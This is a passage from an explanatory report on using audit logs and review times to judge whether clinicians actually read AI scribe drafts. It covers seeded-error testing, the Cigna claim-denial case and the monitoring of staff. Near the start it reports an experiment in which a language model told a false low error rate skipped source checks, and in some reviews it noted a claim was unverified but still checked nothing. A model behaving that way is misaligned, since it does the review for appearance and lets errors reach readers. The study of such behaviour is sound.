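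In one part of the experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups. The model caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. In another part, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the model in some reviews that the rate was 3%. In 29 of the 40 reviews with the false rate, the model made no lookups. It missed a wrong figure in 9 of those 40 reviews, compared with none when given the true rate.

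A third set of 40 reviews included the same false figure and an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. The instruction hardly helped. In 26 of these reviews, the model noted that the figure was unverified but checked nothing.

In 20 reviews across all three sets, the model looked up a line that revealed the error, and it fixed the figure every time. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where it had not looked up such a line, so checking the relevant source perfectly predicted whether the error was fixed.

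People are unlikely to do as well. A lookup in this experiment returned the right number with almost nothing around it, and a language model doesn't get bored. A clinician may open a list of 14 medications and overlook the one that matters. She may also catch errors without looking anything up, because she was in the room and remembers the dose. The experiment is still a good reason to record source checks as well as time, and then test how well they predict the errors people catch.

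Lijo also uses a formula from search theory for the share of errors caught after V minutes of checking:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error. If κ were 40 seconds, a clinician would catch 39% of errors in 20 seconds, 63% in 40 and 86% in 80, so each extra second would add less than the one before. The formula fits Lijo's own data only roughly. It predicts that three lookups would catch 62% of errors, but they caught 48%.

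A clinician's curve would probably also level off below 100%. If she never opens the chart and can recognise only 60% of errors from memory, rereading the draft won't help her find the rest. Multiplying the formula by 0.6 accounts for this, and she would then catch 52% of errors in 80 seconds. Opening a source can raise the 60% limit.

### Logging source checks

Many audit logs already contain part of the data needed for this test. *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson, 2026) describes a row recording that an emergency physician opened a CT result at 07:42. If a draft describing the scan had been waiting for her, the row would be evidence that she went to check the draft.

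To use this, an analyst has to link each opening to a draft and decide whether it was relevant. If a draft gives a patient's potassium as 4.1 and the laboratory reported 5.9, opening that laboratory result is a relevant check, but opening an X-ray isn't. The most useful items to log are the transcript or recording of the visit, test results, the medication and allergy lists, and earlier notes. The transcript matters most for omissions because it may be the only record of the missing statement. It is usually stored in the scribe's software, so the vendor has to supply the log of when it was opened.

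If the log shows no check, that is weak evidence that the clinician didn't verify the draft. She may have looked at the result before the draft appeared, or the health record may display the medication list beside the draft without a click. She may also have remembered the facts correctly.

It is also hard to tell whether checking sources helps clinicians catch errors. A clinician often opens the medication list because a dose already looks wrong, so her suspicion may contribute more to catching the error than the list does. And if a hospital starts rewarding the number of sources opened, clinicians can open them without reading them.

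### A local test with seeded errors

A hospital can test its measure by planting errors in drafts and varying how much time clinicians have. The steps below are for a hospital that has already compared its audit log with observed reviews.

1. Keep seeded drafts out of real charts. A clinician who misses a planted dose might sign it, and one who half-remembers it might act on it later. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes an isolated system for testing tools that handle patient messages, which suits seeded replies as well. Tell clinicians beforehand that nobody will use the results to discipline them. Eberhard and colleagues regard using audit logs to assess individuals as high-risk, needing its own justification and oversight.
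2. Give reviewers something to remember. Clinicians check visit notes partly from memory, and in a test system they have never met the patient. One solution is for each clinician to conduct short consultations with actors and then review the drafts. Replies to patients are easier to test, because the message and a fictional chart contain most of what she needs.
3. Plant realistic errors. *ReXErr* (2024) describes a method, developed with radiologists, for generating plausible errors in radiology reports and labelling each one. For scribes, suitable errors include a wrong dose, a missing allergy, an invented examination, and a treatment recorded as given after the clinician had taken it back, which Fox and colleagues found in two products. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a resident inserted the errors and senior radiologists agreed on which to keep. A similar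 panel can remove errors that are trivial or debatable.
4. Plant only one error per draft. *Satisfaction of search* found that both untrained people and radiologists tended to stop searching an image too early once they had found a first target. With two errors in a draft, the obvious one may hide the other. Avoid errors that give themselves away, too. In Lijo's experiment, the model caught 89% of errors that duplicated another figure in the brief and 44% to 67% of the other kinds.
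5. Make a correct and an incorrect version of every draft, and show each clinician only one of them. The correct versions show how long a review takes when there is nothing to fix. They also reveal how often clinicians "correct" something that was right.
6. Keep errors fairly rare. Naito notes that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them, so a test with errors in half the drafts will make people look too good. In Shen and colleagues' sample of 800 real radiology reports, the error rate was 14.6%. One draft in five is a reasonable compromise between realism and the number of drafts the test needs.
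7. Set the pace at random. Have every clinician review some drafts with as much time as she wants and others in about half her usual time. Comparing each clinician with herself removes differences in reading speed and experience, and random assignment stops the hard drafts from collecting in the slow group.
8. Randomise the order of drafts, and alternate which pace comes first. In four radiology experiments that *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* analysed, the time per case fell by 9% to 23% during the session. If everyone began with the unhurried drafts, the effect of pace would be mixed up with practice and fatigue.
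9. Score the signed text without knowing the pace. An error counts as caught if the clinician corrected it or rejected the draft because of it. Record the time on the draft and any relevant source she opened.

The number of seeded drafts depends on how large a difference the hospital wants to detect. If clinicians catch a share p₁ of errors when hurried and p₂ when unhurried, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is

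drafts per pace = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 50% to 70% takes 91 seeded drafts at each pace. A rise to 65% takes 167, and a rise to 60% takes 385. Twenty clinicians who each review 10 seeded drafts at each pace would provide 200 at each pace, enough to detect a rise to 65%. If one draft in five is seeded with an error, each clinician has to review 100 drafts in all, probably over two sessions.

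The formula treats every review as independent, but reviews by the same clinician tend to be similar, and some clinicians will benefit more from extra time than others. The analysis has to account for both. Lijo ran simulations with 16 workers whose benefit from a tool varied. The 95% confidence intervals calculated without grouping results by worker contained the true value only 88% of the time. A method that left out one worker at a time reached 95%. Because reviews are grouped by clinician, adding clinicians usually helps more than giving more drafts to the same few clinicians.

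The main result is the difference in errors caught between the two paces. The hospital should also report the share of errors caught in each time band, to help people interpret real review times. Setting the bands relative to the reading floor accounts for the draft's length. The figures below are invented, and the times exclude time spent correcting errors.

| Time on the draft | Seeded drafts | Errors caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
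|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the reading floor | 40 | 8 | 20% | 10% to 35% |
| 1 to 2 times the floor | 120 | 54 | 45% | 36% to 54% |
| 2 to 4 times the floor | 160 | 96 | 60% | 52% to 67% |
| Over 4 times the floor | 80 | 48 | 60% | 49% to 70% |

In this example, longer review time is associated with more errors caught, up to about twice the reading floor. Beyond four times the floor, extra time makes no visible difference. Clinicians caught a fifth of the errors in reviews too short for a full reading, presumably because they went straight to the part that was wrong. The table should also have a separate version for each type of error, since extra time may help clinicians catch wrong doses but not omissions. Another version should separate reviews by whether the clinician opened the relevant source.

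The bands are weaker evidence than the comparison between paces, because clinicians still chose how long to spend on each draft within the limits they had. If the catch rate rises steeply across the bands but unhurried reviews catch no more errors than hurried ones, draft difficulty or individual habits probably explain the rise. A finding of no difference should include its confidence interval, because with 200 seeded drafts at each pace and about half the errors caught, the true difference could still be nearly 10 percentage points in either direction.

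## Interpreting a very short review and deciding what to do

Suppose a log shows that a clinician opened a draft with 320 newly written words and signed it nine seconds later. Reading it would take 19 seconds even at 1,000 words a minute, so almost any rule will flag this review. The hospital then has to find out whether she read the draft at some other time and whether the signed note is safe to leave in the chart.

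### Checking a flagged review

1. Check the note first. A wrong dose can harm the patient while managers are still arguing about who read what. Another clinician should compare the signed note with the transcript and the chart, and report any error at once.
2. Save the raw log, the AI draft and the signed note. Compare the scribe's clock with the health record's, because a 20-second difference between them can create a short review or hide one.
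3. Add up every view of the draft by the person who signed it, on every device. Compare the total with the reading floor for the newly written words at a very high speed. If the total is above the floor, the log can't support a claim that she didn't have time to read the draft.
4. Look for the log entries in the table below, each of which would support an innocent explanation.
5. Look at her other reviews. Many flags are false alarms, so one in a month means little.
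6. Ask her how she reviewed the draft before showing her the time. Few people remember one note out of thirty, so "I don't remember" isn't an admission.
7. Write down a narrow conclusion, such as "explained by an earlier view", "not read in full during the logged time" or "undetermined".

In the invented example, the scribe's own log shows that the same clinician had the draft open on her phone for 74 seconds from 12:31. Her total time is 83 seconds, which works out to 231 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed.

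| Explanation | Log entry that would support it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She had just seen the patient | The recording ended a few minutes before she opened the draft | Whether she read the draft at all |
| She had read it earlier | An earlier view of the same version by the same user | Whether the text changed afterwards |
| She had read it on another device | A view under her account in the scribe's log | Whether that log is complete |
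| A colleague had checked it | A view or edit by another named user | Whether the colleague checked the content |
| She signed a batch she had already read | Several views of normal length, then several signatures seconds apart | Whether every draft in the batch had a view |

The first explanation is the weakest. Knowing the case would help her read faster, but the gain would have to be enormous for her to read 320 words in 9 seconds. Even if she remembers the patient, she also has to read the draft to know what the software wrote.

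A colleague's check differs from other explanations for a very short review because the clinician who signed may still not have read the draft. Whether that is acceptable depends on the hospital's rules about who may check a note and what a signature means. Even if it is not, a nurse who compared every dose with the medication list may have done the patient more good than a quick read by the doctor.

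Review time measured from the previous signature can be misleading when a clinician signs drafts in batches. A doctor might read twelve drafts over 20 minutes and then sign them all in half a minute. Her signatures would be less than 3 seconds apart on average, and a report based on those gaps would make the drafts look unread.

A missing log entry is weaker evidence than a present one. If the AI scribe doesn't record views on a phone, the absence of a phone view is no evidence that the clinician failed to read the draft. The hospital should find out what the system records before asking her to explain a gap.

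### Long reviews without attention

Long review times deserve the same suspicion as proof of care, because the clinician may have been interrupted while the draft was open. The log sometimes records signs of an interruption, such as an order for a different patient or a login at another computer. If a draft was open for six minutes and the log shows that the clinician spent five of them typing in another patient's chart, she had at most a minute for the draft.

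If a clinician walks away from an open draft, the audit log may record nothing until the computer locks. Heilmeyer and colleagues report that workstations in Freiburg lock after 15 minutes without mouse or keyboard activity, so a draft there could gain 15 minutes of dwell time with nobody in the room. The lock is worth logging because an analyst can then subtract the time since the last input when estimating how long someone was probably present. The analyst can still include that time in the upper limit on reading time when assessing a claim that nobody read the draft.

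A compulsory wait like Capio's produces a different pattern. If the software blocks transfers for 20 seconds and 40% of them happen between the 20th and 22nd second, many clinicians were evidently waiting for the button. Splitting the transfers by draft length helps to show whether they could have read the draft. If clinicians transfer 400-word drafts at 21 seconds as often as 40-word drafts, most of those sending the long ones can't have read them in full during the wait.

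### Sixty-six seconds in the morning, 45 in the afternoon

A real fall in review time can have several causes. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, Doss, Aryee and colleagues (2026) gave one hand surgeon AI drafts for 68 new patients. ChatGPT-3.5 had written the drafts from recordings of the visits. Editing took an average of 66.1 seconds for the 33 morning visits and 44.8 seconds for the 35 afternoon visits.

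Doss and colleagues didn't test the difference between morning and afternoon, and they don't claim that the surgeon was tired by the afternoon and stopped reading properly. Their published averages and standard deviations imply a fall of 21 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 34 seconds if the edits were independent. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but at least four others remain.

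The surgeon may have become tired or hurried, or may have edited faster with practice. The afternoon cases may also have been simpler. There is some evidence for this, because the notes the surgeon wrote without AI also took less time in the afternoon (77.6 seconds against 85.1). But that is a fall of only 9%, while editing time fell by 32%, so simpler cases would have to affect editing far more than writing. The afternoon drafts may also have been better. Six of the 68 drafts contained critical errors, typically after visits with quiet speech or background noise, and a few more of those in the morning would raise the morning's average editing time.

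| Explanation | What else should be true | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or haste | More errors remain in the afternoon notes | Signed notes compared with transcripts |
| Practice | Editing also gets faster from week to week | The date and order of every edit |
| Simpler cases | The gap shrinks among visits of equal complexity | Complexity ratings for each session |
| Better drafts | Fewer afternoon drafts needed major corrections | Draft errors and word counts for each session |

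A resident rated the complexity of every visit, so the researchers could check the third explanation with data they already have, but they reported the ratings only for the whole sample.

The fatigue explanation is harder to judge because the paper doesn't report when the surgeon edited each draft. The surgeon wrote a conventional note straight after each visit, but edited the AI drafts in the middle of the clinic session or at the end of the day. "Morning" and "afternoon" refer only to when the patient came. The surgeon had also already written up every visit, which probably made the editing faster, and a clinician who relies on a scribe wouldn't have that advantage.

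An experiment could separate these causes better than a regression. The surgeon could edit drafts from both sessions in random order, half at midday and half in the evening, with errors deliberately added to some of them. If the surgeon worked faster in the evening and missed more errors, fatigue or haste would be the likely cause. If the surgeon worked faster but caught just as many, a manager would have no reason to worry about the 45 seconds.

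### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known public use of review time as evidence concerns insurance claims, not AI drafts. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis codes that Cigna accepts for it. Cigna pays automatically if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to one of its doctors. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former doctor said that 50 claims took 10 seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

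ProPublica did not publish the calculation behind the 1.2 seconds. A follow-up by ProPublica attributes the figure to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes dashboards from January and February 2022 that listed a "handle time" for each type of task. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took to decide, while former Cigna doctors said it was the most they were supposed to spend. The article doesn't say whether the 1.2 seconds was a handle time. If it was, Cigna and the former doctors disagree about whether it is a measurement or a target.

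The case against careful review doesn't depend on that number. According to the spreadsheet, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which had 41 weekdays, or 328 hours at eight hours a day. If she had done nothing else at work, she would have had just under 10 seconds per claim. If she had worked around the clock for all 59 days, she would have had 42 seconds. This calculation, the capacity test, requires only the number of claims and the length of the period.

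The count could be wrong. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the figures were total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them. It later told Rucker and Armstrong that their copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but wouldn't say how. An error would have to be very large to matter, because even with a tenth as many claims, she would have had less than 100 seconds for each.

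### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

In its public reply, a web page headed *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna mostly argues that the system is harmless, and it doesn't mention the 1.2 seconds. It says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims subject to it are paid automatically, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. It also says that the system involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning.

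In court, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph of the complaint that contains the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where both sides summarised their positions, Cigna called the figure inaccurate, without giving its own, and argued that it wouldn't support the patients' claims anyway. Cigna said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information sent with the claim.

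Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a review has to include. A doctor who knows the coverage policy by heart might need only a second to see that two codes don't match, but nobody can read a patient's history in that time. The figure, if correct, is strong evidence that the doctors didn't open patient files, but it doesn't show that a particular denial was wrong under Cigna's policy. A hospital using AI drafts likewise has to decide what its clinicians should read before it criticizes them for reading too fast.

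The lawsuit, Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, began in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), those claims survived because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

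By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked to file their written arguments on class certification between 29 October 2026 and 15 March 2027. Class certification decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone in their position. Trial was then scheduled for 30 November 2027. The parties are sharing depositions with a similar case in Connecticut, Snyder v. Cigna. Neither case has reached trial, so the 1.2-second figure remains an allegation, which Cigna denies.

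### Why a batch average says more than one interval

An average over thousands of reviews supports a stronger conclusion than a single time stamp, partly because random timing errors tend to cancel. It also limits how many of the reviews can have been long. If a share q of the reviews lasted at least t seconds, they alone add q × t to the average, so

q ≤ average time / t

The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, so they can have spent 30 seconds or more on at most 4% of the claims, however they divided their time. Spending 30 seconds on each of that 4% would have used all the review time.

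But any one patient's claim could be among the 4%. Batch signing also means that a claim may have no review time of its own, only a share of the batch's. ProPublica's main example was a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. The average makes it very unlikely that anyone studied his file before the first denial, but proof would require a record of whether the reviewer had opened it. (An outside reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid.)

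The same limit applies to AI drafts if the average includes all the time the signers had the drafts open. Suppose a department's clinicians average 6 seconds on drafts of about 300 words, which take 18 seconds to read at 1,000 words a minute. They can have read no more than a third of the drafts in full. But if they read drafts in the scribe's app, the health record's log could show the same 6-second average because it leaves out that time.

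### Audit trails in malpractice cases

Malpractice lawyers usually call the audit log the audit trail, and patients have had to go to court to get it. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes Vargas v. Lee, in which a man developed gangrene after foot surgery at a New York hospital in 2012 and needed an amputation. He asked for the audit trail to check that the hospital had given him his complete records, and the hospital objected. The appeal court ruled in his favor, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Audit Trail, i.e., Metadata Showing Who Accessed Plaintiff’s Medical Records* (2019). The court decided whether he could have the audit trail, but did not decide what anyone had read.

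Davenport, a retired family physician and trial lawyer, describes a case in which the log did undermine the doctor's record. The patient survived but was left with a weakened heart. The case looked defensible, and an expert witness supported the care described in the chart. The patient's lawyer then subpoenaed the metadata, which showed that the physician had written and signed the whole visit note while a nurse was still taking the patient's vital signs.

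That evidence is much stronger than a short interval because it depends on the order of events. Neither fast reading nor an earlier view can explain a note about a visit that hadn't happened yet. Anyone checking AI drafts should look for similar evidence, such as a signature entered before the recording ended or before the software finished the draft. The clocks have to agree, but a clock error is unlikely to explain a gap of several minutes.

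The order of entries in a log can also mislead. JD Supra describes a nurse who said she had watched a fetal heart monitor throughout an eight-hour shift, while the mother said she had seen the nurse only once or twice. The audit trail showed that the nurse had made most of her entries at the end of the shift. She explained that she had kept handwritten notes, copied them into the record and destroyed them. Nothing in the audit trail could confirm or refute this. The patient's side then asked for the audit trails of the other patients she was monitoring, which could show whether she had been busy elsewhere.

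Audit trails are most useful when someone denies having opened a record. KevinMD (2013) describes a surgical resident who said she hadn't looked at the chart of a patient who wasn't hers. The log showed that she had viewed nine sections over more than 10 minutes. Some systems record more detail. Contemporary OB/GYN cites a study in which a surgery department used its records to see whether residents had opened only a CT scan's report or the images as well, how many images they viewed, and for how long. A lawyer could use such a log to show that a doctor never opened the images, but a record that she opened them wouldn't prove she looked at them properly.

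The most useful evidence for a clinician accused of signing an AI draft unread is often a view of the draft that the ordinary audit log doesn't record. If a hospital keeps the health record's log but lets the scribe's log expire, it may have evidence of the 9 seconds spent viewing the draft in the health record but not of the 74 seconds spent viewing it in the scribe.

### What the rules say about time

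Insurance regulators had no minimum review time to apply to Cigna. ProPublica quotes a California rule that requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and describes a Maryland law that requires reviewing doctors to be objective and flexible. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply. A former California insurance commissioner thought a review lasting only seconds warranted an investigation. They treated the short time as a warning sign, but the legal test was what the doctor did.

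Two newer sets of rules on automated decisions take the same approach. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, require a human reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Neither sets a minimum review time, and neither is about signing clinical notes, so a hospital that adopts a 20-second minimum can't assume it has met a legal standard of meaningful review. Very short review times could still be evidence that nobody did the analysis such rules require.

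### Whether to monitor individual clinicians

The case for monitoring individual clinicians is patient safety. If one doctor in a department of forty signs every draft unread, the department's median review time will hardly change, and her patients will bear nearly all the risk. AI drafts contain errors often enough that some would soon reach her patients' charts. Such monitoring already exists at Capio, where site managers can track edit and transfer rates to make sure that clinicians use the scribe appropriately, according to *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*.

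Records of review time can lead to false accusations, and Cigna's dashboards suggest that managers can also use them to make people hurry. Rucker and Armstrong describe Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who reviewed requests for treatment, a separate job from signing PxDx denials. She read patients' records closely and found mistakes, including a nurse's recommendation to deny an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to the hip. In 2020 Cigna put her on a performance plan and told her to raise her productivity score to at least 70% or risk losing her job.

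Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the score, but the reporters found a formula that reproduced it exactly for 87% of the doctors on the dashboard:

score = (cases handled × time allowed per case) / hours worked

The dashboard allowed 4 minutes for a request for advance approval, so a doctor who took 8 minutes over each one would score 50%, however many mistakes she found. Day kept asking her managers how they measured quality. Cigna called her a disgruntled former employee and said the plan was meant to help her meet basic standards. It said the dashboard was mainly for planning staff numbers, but that managers might raise the figure with a doctor who was far out of line with her peers. Even by Cigna's account, then, the staffing measure was also applied to individual doctors.

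Hospitals could easily end up pressing clinicians to review AI drafts quickly. Many buy AI scribes to save time, and a manager with a list of review times can use it to question the slowest reviewers as well as the fastest. The pharmacy chain Walgreens dropped speed from its pharmacists' performance reviews in 2022, after some pharmacists said judging them on speed could lead to dangerous mistakes.

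Staff also have a privacy interest in these records, because a log of every click shows when a doctor took a break and how late she worked. Hospitals collected the logs for security, and European data protection law restricts the use of personal data for a new purpose. German works councils have a say in whether employers introduce software that can monitor staff. Labour and data protection law kept even the Freiburg researchers from collecting individual typing speeds and workloads in advance. Elsewhere the limits may come from a union contract or the hospital's own policy, so a hospital needs legal advice before it builds the list.

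Clinicians who know about the measure can also defeat it easily. A doctor can open a draft, answer her email for a minute and then sign. Her dwell time will be long even though she hasn't read the draft. Active time is only a little harder to fake, since she can move the mouse. Once people do this, the measure also becomes less reliable at the group level, because the hospital can no longer tell how common short reviews are.

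A hospital can compare the months before and after it announces that it tracks review time to see whether clinicians have started leaving windows open to make their reviews look longer. They probably have if very short reviews disappear but clinicians correct no more errors and open no more sources than before. Review time that rises by the same amount for short and long drafts would also suggest this.

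These objections are weaker when nobody's pay or job depends on the times. The most sensible default is to report review times for groups and show each clinician her own figures privately. Investigating a named clinician should require a separate reason, such as a serious error in a signed note, a complaint, or more signed drafts than anyone could have read in the time available.

### Evidence for each use

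| Use | Evidence it needs | Names needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A clinician's times over several weeks, with draft lengths and views on all devices | Only to the clinician |
| Staffing | Total words to review, time available, and a local measurement of careful review | No |
| Audit sampling | Flagged notes and a random sample, both checked for errors | Only to contact the signer about an error |
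| Discipline | A complete log, tested for accuracy, with independent evidence and the clinician's account | Yes |

A fairly rough measure can be good enough for feedback because the clinician knows things that the log doesn't record. If she always reads on her phone, she will see why her times look short. The feedback report should show her a few of her own drafts beside the times and leave out rankings, which encourage people to compete on the number.

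Basing staffing on current review times is risky because, in a department where clinicians already skim AI drafts, they will get only enough time to skim.

Audit sampling uses a short review as a reason to check the note, without judging the clinician. It should always include a random sample. If auditors found errors in 15 of 50 flagged notes and 6 of 50 random ones, the flag would be helping them find bad notes, although with samples this small the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 34 percentage points. If both samples had the same share of errors, the auditors would do better to choose notes by type of content, such as new medications. The random sample also picks up errors that clinicians missed during long reviews, which a flag for short reviews can't find.

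Disciplining a clinician requires far more evidence, since a mistake can end a career. The log has to cover every place where the clinician could have read the draft, and the hospital has to have tested the log on reviews of similar length. The clinician should see the raw entries and have time to look for missing ones. Even then, a pattern of short reviews needs support from evidence that doesn't depend on reading speed, such as a note signed before the visit took place, or a series of signed notes with errors that any reader would notice, like another patient's name in the first line.
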